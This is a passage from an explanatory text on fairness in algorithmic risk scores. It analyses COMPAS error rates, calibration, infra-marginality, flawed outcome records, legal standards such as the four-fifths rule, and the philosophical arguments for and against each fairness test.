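Chouldechova summarises two replies that used other tests. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, pointed to the fourth row and argued that the score satisfies predictive parity. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp argued that the right test is calibration, in the sense of sufficiency, and used logistic regression to show that COMPAS passes it. The two sides disagreed because they had chosen tests that conflict when base rates differ, not because they disputed the data.

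The fourth row supports Northpointe, since a difference of 3.8 percentage points is about what chance could produce in groups of this size. The last row does not, because among defendants with a low label, the reoffending rate was 6.2 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the margin of error is only about 3.3 points.

This looks like a failure of sufficiency, but wide bins probably explain much of it. The low label covers four score values, and white defendants' scores cluster near the bottom of the scale while black defendants' scores are spread evenly. The difference nearly vanishes at a single score value. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

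The base rates in ProPublica's COMPAS data are too high. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica misapplied the two-year cutoff and kept too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting the mistake lowers the reoffending rate for all defendants from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, and the extra reoffenders don't alter the mix of scores in their group if they are typical of it. The correction has a larger effect on the share of flagged people who reoffend, which would fall from 63% to about 54% for black defendants and from 59% to about 50% for white defendants if the surplus is unrelated to race and score. The comparison between the groups would be much the same, but anyone who used the original data to convert a COMPAS score into a probability would overstate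 the risk.

### Gaps at other thresholds and among people with similar records

Critics objected that ProPublica's cutoff was too low, and some suggested flagging only scores above seven. Chouldechova analysed the 6,150 black and white defendants and found large gaps in both error rates at that cutoff and across the range of possible cutoffs. Chouldechova also doubts that the higher cutoff is suitable, because it misses many more reoffenders and published estimates put the cost of missing one at 2.6 to 15 times the cost of a false alarm.

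A second objection was that the gap might come from defendants with long records or serious charges. Chouldechova compared people with similar numbers of previous offences, then did the same for those charged only with misdemeanours. The false positive rate rose with the number of previous offences in both races, but it was still higher for black defendants than for white defendants with similar numbers. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.65 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and type of charge reduced the ratio to about 1.7.

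These results show that criminal record alone doesn't explain the gap, but they don't show that the score treats race unfairly. Base rates can differ between races even among people with the same number of previous offences, and the theorems then apply within that set too. The regression also adjusts for only four characteristics, while COMPAS draws on more than a hundred. A policymaker who wants to remove the gap has to decide at which level to demand equality because, as Chouldechova notes, equal false positive rates overall would not guarantee equal rates among first offenders.

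### COMPAS in the identity

Chouldechova's identity multiplies the odds of reoffending, the number of false alarms per correct flag and the true positive rate to give the false positive rate:

- black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448;
- white defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235.

The false positive rate is 1.91 times as high for black defendants. Dividing the first line by the second, factor by factor, shows where this comes from:

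1.63 × 0.85 × 1.38 = 1.91.

The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63 to the ratio of false positive rates, so black defendants would still have faced a false positive rate 63% higher if the other two factors had been equal. The higher share of correct flags among black defendants reduces the ratio slightly, and their higher true positive rate increases it. The surplus of reoffenders in ProPublica's data would leave the 1.63 unchanged if it is unrelated to race, because it would multiply the odds of reoffending in both groups by the same amount.

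The higher true positive rate can arise simply because more members of one group have high scores, as in the worked example, so it is not evidence of a separate fault.

Step 4 gives the forced gap in average scores. It requires calibrated scores instead of labels, so each defendant gets the reoffending rate of people with the same race and label. That rate is 0.63 or 0.35 for black defendants and 0.59 or 0.29 for white defendants. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.226 and the variance of the outcome is 0.249, so C is 0.907. With Q at 0.0579, the forced gap is 0.0525. The actual separation gap is also 0.0525, so it does not exceed the minimum.

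This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a calibrated score's separation gap equals the minimum for most pairs of groups, whether the model is good or bad. Comparing how well the score predicts in each group is more informative. The two labels explain 7.6% of the variance in reoffending among black defendants and 8.7% among white defendants. ProPublica likewise found that COMPAS ranked a random pair of defendants correctly about 62% of the time within each race.

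COMPAS therefore predicts about equally badly for both races, and its inaccuracy makes the forced gap large. A better model could narrow the gap, but perhaps not by much. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model to predict violent reoffending from the available features, without race, and raised the chance of ranking a reoffender above a non-reoffender from 73% to 75%. None of these checks tests the accuracy of the outcome records, which show arrests rather than crimes.

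### From unequal error rates to unequal penalties

A forced gap can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule in which everyone flagged gets the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by

(longest − shortest) × (difference in false positive rates).

Among people who do reoffend, the difference in false negative rates replaces the last term. The derivation takes one step because, under this rule, the average sentence for any set of people depends only on what share of them are flagged.

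If the guidelines leave a range of twelve months, then based on the COMPAS figures, black defendants who would not reoffend would get sentences averaging 2.6 months longer than those of white defendants who would not reoffend. Among defendants who would reoffend, the difference is 2.4 months. If the shortest sentence is no prison, a black defendant who would not reoffend is 1.9 times as likely to go to prison as a white defendant who would not. COMPAS flagged 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend and 52% of white defendants who did reoffend, so the first group's average sentence would be less than a month shorter than the second's.

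Chouldechova used sentence ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines to test the rule on the Broward defendants, along with a gentler rule that raises the sentence step by step with the score. Under both rules, black defendants received longer average sentences at nearly every level of offence, whether or not they reoffended. The exception was the most serious level, which included few people and showed no significant difference.

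The sentences in the calculation are hypothetical. Broward County used the score mainly for release before trial, and the calculation assumes that every defendant has the same prior record. It also assumes that being flagged is a burden. Federal probation officers use a similar score to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and there a higher false positive rate means more help for people who don't need it.

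### A calibrated score that ignores one group's features

Suppose the developer in the worked example ignores every feature for group B and gives all its members a score of 0.3, B's base rate. Group A's scores stay at 0.7 and 0.2.

| | Original score | Everyone in B gets 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Forced gap, C × Q | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| Separation gap | 0.075 | 0.083 |
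| Difference in average score, people with the outcome | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Difference in average score, people without it | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| People flagged in B | 200 | 0 |
| Variance explained in B | 19% | 0% |

The new score is still calibrated in both groups, but it flags nobody in B and so misses all 300 people there who have the outcome, 140 of whom the original score flagged. If a flag leads to treatment, nobody in B receives it. If a flag leads to detention, everyone in B is released, including 200 people with a 70% risk, while people in A with the same risk are detained.

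The forced-gap calculation doesn't reveal the fault either. Ignoring B's features raises the mean squared error, which raises the forced gap by exactly as much as the actual gap. An auditor who looked only at harmless people would even see an improvement, because the difference between the two groups' average scores falls from 0.14 to 0.08. The last row of the table should prompt questions, because it shows that the score explains 24% of the variance in A and none in B.

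Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how someone could use a calibrated score to discriminate on purpose. In their example, 20% of black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a decision-maker detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The algorithm gives black defendants risks of 10%, 20% or 40% but gives every white defendant 20%. The score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet only black defendants are detained. They compare this with redlining, in which lenders judged applicants by neighbourhood alone and so turned away creditworthy people from minorities. In their example, though, the ignored information is about the favoured group rather than the harmed one.

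A less obvious version adds random noise to one group's risk estimates and then recalibrates them. This pulls the scores towards the group's average, and they still look like plausible risks. Nobody can tell from scores and outcomes alone whether the developer added noise or started with poor data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues knew of no organisation that had done this deliberately, but carelessness can have the same effect.

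The auditor therefore needs the features as well as the scores. Training a new model on B's records with every available feature would reveal the 200 people with a 70% risk, and the original developer would have to explain why the score didn't identify them. If the new model also couldn't distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk members of B, the more likely explanation would be that the features are poor predictors of risk in B. This check can't detect useful features that nobody collected for B.

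### Error rates also depend on how risk is spread

Two groups can have equal base rates, perfectly accurate risk estimates and the same threshold, and still have different error rates. For example, half the people in the first group have a risk of 0.2 and half have a risk of 0.4. In the second group, half have a risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.5. Both base rates are 30%.

| | First group | Second group |
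|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, threshold 0.35 | 43% | 36% |
| True positive rate, threshold 0.35 | 67% | 83% |
| Outcome rate among people flagged, threshold 0.35 | 40% | 50% |
| False positive rate, threshold 0.45 | 0% | 36% |

At a threshold of 0.35, the rule flags half of each group, but the flagged half of the first group contains more harmless people. At 0.45, it flags nobody in the first group, and the second group has the higher false positive rate. No one's risk has changed, and both thresholds treat people with the same risk alike.

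Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard if the margin, the risk at which a person just qualifies for a flag, is the same for both. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the margin, including people far from it. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are therefore a poor guide to whether a decision-maker is biased.

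Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in the Broward data. They applied their model of violent reoffending, which did not use race, to 3,377 defendants and set a single threshold that would detain 30% of them. This threshold would have detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would have detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. More black defendants had high estimated risks, partly because more of them had previous arrests.

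The same problem affects the outcome rate among flagged people. Researchers have long used this rate to test human decisions for bias, reasoning that if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank must have held them to a higher standard. In the table, this outcome test would suggest that the second group faces a higher threshold, because 50% of its flagged members have the outcome, compared with 40% in the first, but the threshold is 0.35 for both. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can mislead in practice as well. They replaced it with a method that estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together. An auditor of an algorithm seldom needs such a method, because they can read the threshold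 directly.

Infra-marginality explains an error-rate gap only if the spread of risk is real. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the available data usually limit which features a designer can use, so the designer can do little to alter the spread. The flat score of 0.3 in group B is an example of how a designer can still alter it.

### What differences between subgroups can show

A difference in accuracy or error rates between groups does not reliably indicate a fault, although auditors often treat it as one. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined several ways in which groups can differ. In none of them does the best possible score guarantee equal performance, even when the data represent the population well.

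Two of these cases suit different kinds of audit. In the first, the groups differ in their features, but people with the same features have the same risk regardless of group. The best possible score then satisfies sufficiency without using group membership, and the differences in features explain any difference in the score's performance between groups.

In the second situation, the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. The disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both. A score based on symptoms alone then has equal error rates in both groups and fails sufficiency. Suppose a test detects 80% of cases and gives false alarms to 10% of healthy people. Of those who test positive, 89% are ill in a group where half have the disease, but only 47% are ill in a group where a tenth have it. Equal error rates are a warning sign here because the same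 test result implies a different chance of disease in each group.

Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a reweighted population to find out what explains a difference in the model's performance. They choose a variable, such as the score or the features, and weight the whole population so that the variable is distributed as it is in the group. If the model performs the same on the weighted population as on the group, the variable explains the difference.

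In the original worked example, decisions are correct for 74% of group A and 78% of group B, and the groups' different mixes of scores explain all of the difference. In both groups, decisions are correct for 70% of people who score 0.7 and 80% of people who score 0.2. In group A, 60% of people score 0.7 and 40% score 0.2. Weighting the whole population to that mix gives an accuracy of 74%, the same as A's. Controlling for the score in this way is a test of sufficiency.

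It therefore doesn't help with the flat score, which also satisfies sufficiency. Controlling for the features does work in that case. Among people with high-risk features, the average squared error is 0.37 in B and 0.21 in A. But Pfohl and colleagues warn that this check can miss a bad model that does not use group membership. Such a model gives the same wrong score to everyone with the same features, so the groups look alike once the features match.

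Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In simulations with 50,000 training and 20,000 test records, adding group membership improved the scores whenever it carried extra information, unless the features already revealed the group. They then used Californian census data to predict income and enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved prediction for nearly every group, and features alone did not explain the differences in performance. Features explained more of the differences for income. One small category, labelled "Other", still failed sufficiency after race was added to the model, but training a separate model for each group corrected this.

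The way people were selected into the data can undermine all of these checks. If selection depends only on the outcome, as with ProPublica's surplus of reoffenders, a score that satisfies sufficiency in the data also satisfies it in the population, but it is no longer calibrated there. If selection depends on both the outcome and the group, sufficiency in the data guarantees neither sufficiency nor calibration in the population. An auditor can't detect such selection from the selected records alone.

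### Two medical scores

Petersen and colleagues trained a model to predict diagnoses of major depression from demographic information in a national register. The training data included about 240,000 people, and the validation and test data together included about the same number. Overall calibration was very good, with an error below 0.01, but it was clearly worse for some groups, mostly small ones. The probability that the model scored a patient with depression higher than one without it ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across groups.

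That range doesn't show that the model is at fault, if Pfohl and colleagues' argument is right. Demographic information may be less predictive of depression in some groups. Petersen and colleagues list other possible causes, including too few records, missing features that matter more for some groups, and noisier diagnoses. Whatever the cause, groups that are harder to predict get fewer extreme scores, so a clinic that treats patients with the highest scores first will reach those groups later. Group B had the same problem in a more severe form.

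The researchers chose as many people with depression as without it, so the calibration figure applies to a population in which half the people are depressed. In the country as a whole, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a risk much lower than 50%.

The groups in that study were chosen in advance, whereas Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search for groups that were not specified beforehand. Their method orders patients by one characteristic at a time, such as age, and compares how quickly deaths and predicted deaths accumulate along that order. It splits the patients where the two diverge most, then repeats this within each part until any remaining differences could be due to chance. In simulations with 1,000 people, it reported a difference about 5% of the time when none existed and 94% of the time when there was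 a large one.

Neher and Wolfson applied this method to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data on 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s. All six predicted about equally well and were generally well calibrated overall. But one of the most detailed models substantially underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no previous cardiovascular disease. It overestimated risk for 5,993 American patients with less severe signs. Most of the groups were defined by three or more characteristics, so checks by age or sex alone would have missed them. The patterns largely held up in separate test data. However, the method picks groups because their errors look large, and Neher and Wolfson treat the sizes of those errors as exploratory.

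Treatment can make a model look miscalibrated when it isn't. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with high scores, fewer of them die and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate how many patients would have died under a single reference treatment. This estimate is fairly safe in a randomised trial, but with ordinary hospital records it depends on knowing why each patient received the treatment.

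### Patterns, likely causes and next checks

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated in each group, similar variance explained, more false positives where the base rate is higher | Different base rates and limited accuracy | Look for features that predict better; examine the outcome records |
| Scores too low or too high throughout one group | Group information missing from the features; treatment that changes outcomes | Add group membership or related features; estimate outcomes without treatment |
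| Scores wrong in the same direction in every group | Too many or too few people with the outcome in the data | Trace how records were selected, then recalibrate on a representative sample |
| Calibrated, but one group's scores bunch around its base rate | Ignored or noisy features; an outcome that is harder to predict in that group | Train a new model on that group; compare errors among people with the same features |
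| Equal base rates but unequal error rates | Different spreads of risk | Compare the score distributions and confirm that the threshold is the same |
| Equal error rates although base rates differ | A score without group membership, where the outcome produces the features | Test calibration in each group |
| Outcome rates differ within a label but not at single scores | Different mixes of scores inside the label | Use narrower bins, or compare each rate with the group's own average score |
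| Large calibration error in a small group only | Chance; too few training records | Add intervals, use a measure corrected for sample size, collect more test data |
| Every listed group passes but complaints continue | Miscalibration in a combination of characteristics | Search for groups in one part of the data and confirm them in another |

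## Choosing which test should give way

After an audit shows that unequal base rates force a gap, someone still has to decide which test the score may fail. The impossibility theorems rule out combinations of tests but do not rank them. The choice depends first on whether the recorded outcome, Y, is accurate. Calibration and separation both compare scores with Y, so errors in the records carry over into both, while demographic parity does not use Y. If the records are sound, the choice depends on what happens to people who are flagged and who is harmed by the mistakes.

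### When the records are wrong

Developers usually train reoffending scores on arrests, because nobody has a list of everyone who reoffended. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 released defendants. In each district, 600 of them have a 50% risk of reoffending and 400 have a 25% risk, so 400 people reoffend. The police arrest 80% of reoffenders in the North but only 40% in the South, and arrest nobody by mistake. A model that knows the district and trains on arrests gives these scores:

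| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| People arrested | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
| Score of the 600 higher-risk people | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Score of the 400 lower-risk people | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| True reoffending rate at score 0.2 | 25% | 50% |
| People flagged at a threshold of 0.3 | 600 | 0 |

The score is calibrated in both districts when measured against arrests. Its separation gap is 0.075, the minimum possible given the recorded base rates, so an auditor would probably clear the model. Neither finding holds when the outcome is reoffending. People who score 0.2 in the South are twice as likely to reoffend as people who score 0.2 in the North. The gap was also avoidable, because the districts have the same base rate of reoffending and the same mix of risks, so a score that gave everyone their true risk would pass all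 four tests.

The usual repair for miscalibration can even do harm here. A model without district as an input would give 0.3 to every higher-risk person and 0.15 to every lower-risk one. Those scores are too low, but people with equal risk get equal scores. The scores would still look miscalibrated in each district when compared with the arrest records, and a developer who fixed this by adding the district would produce the biased score in the table.

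Error rates measured against arrests are misleading too. If the decision-maker flags the 600 higher-risk people in both districts, the false positive rate is 53% in the North and 57% in the South, because more reoffenders are recorded as harmless in the South. The true positive rate is correct, at 75% in both districts, but only because the police in this example miss higher-risk and lower-risk reoffenders equally often.

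The score in the table fails demographic parity because it flags 60% of the North and nobody in the South. This failure correctly indicates a problem only because the true base rates are equal, which arrest records can't establish. The same records would result if the police arrested 80% of reoffenders everywhere and people in the South posed half the risk. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs evidence from outside the records, such as surveys of crime victims.

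Whether arrest data can be trusted was already at issue in a 1976 US Supreme Court case that Hellman (2020) discusses in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. An Oklahoma law let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and the state defended it with figures on arrests for drunk driving. Justice William Brennan doubted the figures because police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home. For reoffending scores, Hellman cites a proposal by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson to use only arrests for serious violent crime, which probably depend less on where the police patrol.

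Flawed records can also understate need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because black patients had less access to care. The score predicted costs about equally well for both races, yet at the cutoff for automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing that disparity would have raised the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

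The remedy there was to predict a better outcome variable, rather than to use a different fairness test. In the researchers' own models, black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 27% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

More data on the wrong outcome would not have helped, because it only brings a model closer to the best possible score for that outcome. If people object to even the best possible score, calibration doesn't resolve their objection, which is why Liu and colleagues consider calibration enough only where people are content with unconstrained learning.

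### The case for calibration

If the records are sound, a simple argument for calibration is that equal scores should justify equal treatment. When a score of 0.6 means a 60% risk in one group and 40% in another, applying a single threshold holds the two groups to different standards. Elzayn and Goldin observe that decisions based on such a score are less well justified in one of the groups.

Hedden (2021) goes further, arguing in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that none of eleven proposed statistical criteria, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for a prediction to be fair. The argument rests on an imaginary case in which each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score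 is above 0.5. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

Suppose 12 people in room A have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
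|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of people predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score, heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The rooms differ in every row except the first, even though their base rates are equal. As in the earlier examples of infra-marginality, this is because risk is spread differently in each room, which makes room A's coins easier to predict. If the algorithm is fair, fairness can't require any of the figures that differ to match. Hedden accepts that unequal rates may still be evidence of unfairness in a real case.

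The coin example is weaker support for calibration than it is evidence against the other tests. The algorithm reports the best possible score, which is always calibrated, so no arrangement of coins could have counted against calibration. Hedden acknowledges that the coins provide no positive argument for calibration and offers a separate one, that a score with different evidential weight in two groups seems to treat people differently because of their group. Hedden also notes that, strictly speaking, this argument supports only sufficiency.

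Calibration can also conflict with a rule against using group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. The score must use the room to be calibrated in both. Hedden is inclined to use the room and give up the rule. A developer who adds sex to a reoffending score makes the same choice.

Critics object that rooms are not like races. Hedden concedes that nobody has oppressed people because of their room, and that the room has no influence on the coin, but replies that a single counterexample shows that a criterion isn't always necessary. That is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the criterion is necessary in practice. Researchers who replied to Hedden argue, in a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, that the coin case doesn't carry over to most automated decision systems in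 use, and that some of the rejected criteria might be necessary there.

Another objection is that a calibrated score does not "mean the same thing" for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Lily Hu's argument that a score calibrated for two races will be miscalibrated for some other group to which the same people belong, unless it predicts perfectly. One such group is everyone who will have the outcome, for whom the only calibrated score is 1. Multicalibration can extend calibration to many groups, but not to all of them.

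Hellman objects that calibration guides belief, whereas fairness usually concerns action. In one example, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends treatment anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. The decision depends on more than the probability. Unequal accuracy also isn't enough to show who has a complaint. If an exam measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's, we need to know whether the errors raise or lower men's marks before calling it unfair to them. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, likewise argues that in ordinary hiring people don't regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias.

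Hedden and Hellman disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Hedden is judging predictions and Hellman is judging how people are treated. Hedden accepts that a decision based on a fair prediction can be unfair. It is consistent to require a calibrated score and still object to how a court uses it.

### The case for separation, and Long's objection

One argument for separation is that a harmless person should not get a high score just because others in the same group have the outcome more often. Elzayn and Goldin describe this principle as horizontal equity, meaning that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a related argument by David Grant that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict a good outcome. Someone from a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan therefore has trouble proving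 it and is harmed by the model's inaccuracy.

Hellman compares groups by the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. A criminal court accepts many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, while airport security searches many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist. A court would clearly be discriminating if it convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. A different balance of errors for each race seems to be the same kind of discrimination. For COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

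However, the ratio can mislead because it also depends on who is being scored. In the first worked example, the decision-maker applies one threshold to everybody, yet the ratio is 2.25 in group A and 0.16 in group B. Hellman recognises this and treats an unequal ratio only as a sign of possible unfairness. An unequal ratio gives the user of a score a reason to spend more on checking the records, and a reason to hesitate to rely even on accurate records if the difference in base rates results from past injustice.

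The philosopher Robert Long rejects equal false positive rates as a standard of fairness altogether. A group's false positive rate can change without any change in how its members are treated. Suppose the police also bring in 500 people from group A who are plainly harmless and score close to zero. The false positive rate in A falls from 36% to 18%, because there are now 1,000 harmless people instead of 500. The 180 already flagged are still flagged and no better off. On Long's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, fairness instead requires giving equal weight to the risk and harm of error in each group.

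Long's argument refutes equal false positive rates as a definition of fairness, but those 180 people still have a complaint because they are harmed by a mistake. They can reasonably ask for better prediction, which Hellman also considers the most promising remedy. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone turn this into a test that doesn't require equal rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. If group B is disadvantaged, the flat score of 0.3 from the audit examples fails this test, even though it is calibrated.

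### The case for demographic parity

Demographic parity is most attractive when nobody trusts the outcome records, as in the example of the two districts. But the true base rates may still differ. If one group really is sicker, selecting equal shares for treatment leaves more of its sick members without care.

A second argument applies even when the records are accurate. Suppose black pupils left school early because their schools were worse, and people who left school early reoffend more often. If a score uses education, they are treated worse now because they were wronged earlier. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and also gives the example of a parole board that holds prisoners longer because childhood abuse made them more likely to reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Benjamin Eidelson focuses instead on the result, arguing that inequality along racial lines does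 harm and that banks should therefore care whether their scores perpetuate it.

These are reasons to narrow a gap in selection rates, but neither implies that the rates must be equal. Hellman holds that other reasons can outweigh the duty not to compound injustice, and public safety might be one of them. Hedden suggests that society may do better to leave the prediction alone and correct the injustice elsewhere, for example through taxes, reparations or criminal justice reform. This is good advice for a government, but a lender can't change the tax system, and its applicants need a decision before anyone else changes it.

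In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) questions all of these tests, arguing that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare. By that standard, equal approval rates aren't a goal in themselves either, because a loan that someone can't repay may leave them worse off.

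### Base rate tracking, a weaker substitute for calibration

A score might keep part of what makes calibration attractive and still treat people with the same outcome alike. In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, which requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. The gap between two groups' average scores must then equal the gap between their base rates.

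*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration. A calibrated score always passes, because its average equals the base rate in every group, but an uncalibrated score can pass too. In the paper's example, two of three people in one group have the outcome and everyone scores 5/6, while one of three people in the other group has it and everyone scores 1/2. The score passes because both averages are 1/6 above their group's base rate.

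Even this weaker condition conflicts with separation. Stewart and colleagues prove it using the version that compares average scores, which is balance for both classes. As before, q is the base rate, x is the average score of people without the outcome and y is the average score of people with it. Then

average score − q = (1 − q)x + qy − q = x − q(x + 1 − y).

Base rate tracking makes the left-hand side the same in both groups, and balance makes x and y the same, so q(x + 1 − y) must also be the same. This requires either equal base rates or x + 1 − y = 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the second case occurs only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

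Eva had suggested that the condition could instead require the average score divided by the base rate to be the same in every group. Stewart and colleagues state, without giving a proof, that this version has the same two exceptions, but there is a third. The ratio equals x(1 − q)/q + y, where q is the base rate and x and y are the average scores of people without and with the outcome. If base rates differ but x and y are the same in every group, the ratios match only when x is zero, and y can then take any value. For example, a score that gives 0.5 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone else passes both tests without being perfect. This exception offers little help in practice because the tests still conflict whenever anyone without the outcome scores above zero.

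Base rate tracking is also too weak to protect individuals. It uses only group averages, so a developer could randomly shuffle the scores within each group and still pass. Eva's reason for the test is that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives airport screening as a counterexample. Everyone's bags go through the same machine although travellers pose different risks, and many people consider that the fair arrangement.

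In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose another weakening of calibration, called spanning, which is compatible with equalized odds even in nontrivial cases. So whether the two tests conflict depends on how strong a form of calibration is required. A user who reads a score of 0.7 as a 70% risk still needs full calibration.

### What a flag leads to and who bears the errors

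The risk threshold for flagging someone should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false positive is k times as bad as a false negative, the decision-maker should flag a person only when the risk exceeds k/(k + 1). The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Hellman takes this to mean that k is 10, which puts the threshold at about 91%. If missing a case of rabies is a thousand times as bad as treating a healthy baby, the threshold is about 0.1%.

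The consequences also determine which gap deserves attention first:

| What a flag brings | Who bears a false positive | Who bears a false negative | Gap to examine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | The harmless person detained | Possible victims of crime | False positive rates |
| Extra medical care | Other patients, if places are scarce | The sick person left out | False negative rates |
| A loan, if a flag means "will repay" | The lender, and a borrower who defaults | The applicant who would have repaid | False negative rates |

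A score used first for one purpose and then for another may therefore need a new assessment, even if nobody changes the model.

The same error may also harm one group more than another. Long would respond by setting different thresholds. In the earlier detention example, the harm was half the benefit of preventing a crime, so the threshold was 50%. For people who would lose a job or a home, the harm might be 60% of that benefit, and the threshold should rise to 60%. However, group membership is a crude guide to such harm, and a court can ask defendants directly about their jobs and homes.

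Errors can also harm people who are never scored. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose position Hellman discusses, would count the effects on a minority group as a whole, including members who are protected from crime. Detaining more black defendants might then be acceptable if it spared enough black victims. Hellman prefers to compare only the people scored. Her comparison fits the complaint of someone detained by mistake, because a stranger's safety does not make up for that person's detention. Huq's comparison is better suited to deciding whether to use the score at all.

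For most risk scores, these arguments favour first checking the outcome the score predicts, keeping the score calibrated, and addressing unequal errors by improving the features, moving the threshold or changing what happens to people who are flagged. A miscalibrated score misleads everyone who uses it, including people trying to help the disadvantaged group. The case for giving up calibration is strongest when the records are badly skewed and no better outcome is available, or when the score is used to share out an opportunity rather than to respond to a risk.

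### Legal standards

American employment law begins with selection rates. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This is a loose form of demographic parity. The hypothetical bank preselected 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones, a ratio of 0.79. If the rule applied to the bank, it would narrowly fail, even though its error rates were equal for both groups.

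Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. They consider it a crude test that often flags the wrong practices and misses others that deserve scrutiny. Its result can depend on whether one compares hiring rates or rejection rates. If an employer hires 10% of one group and 5% of another, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.5, but the ratio of rejection rates (90% to 95%) is 0.95. The rule also ignores sample size. Hiring five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another fails the rule, though chance could easily explain the difference.

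Unequal selection rates alone don't decide a case. An employer can defend a test by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and evidence that the scores predict performance is central to that defence. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against such unintended disparities. The order cannot repeal the employment statute, so individuals can still sue under it. Since 2023, New York City has required annual audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors must report ratios of selection rates, but the city sets no pass mark.

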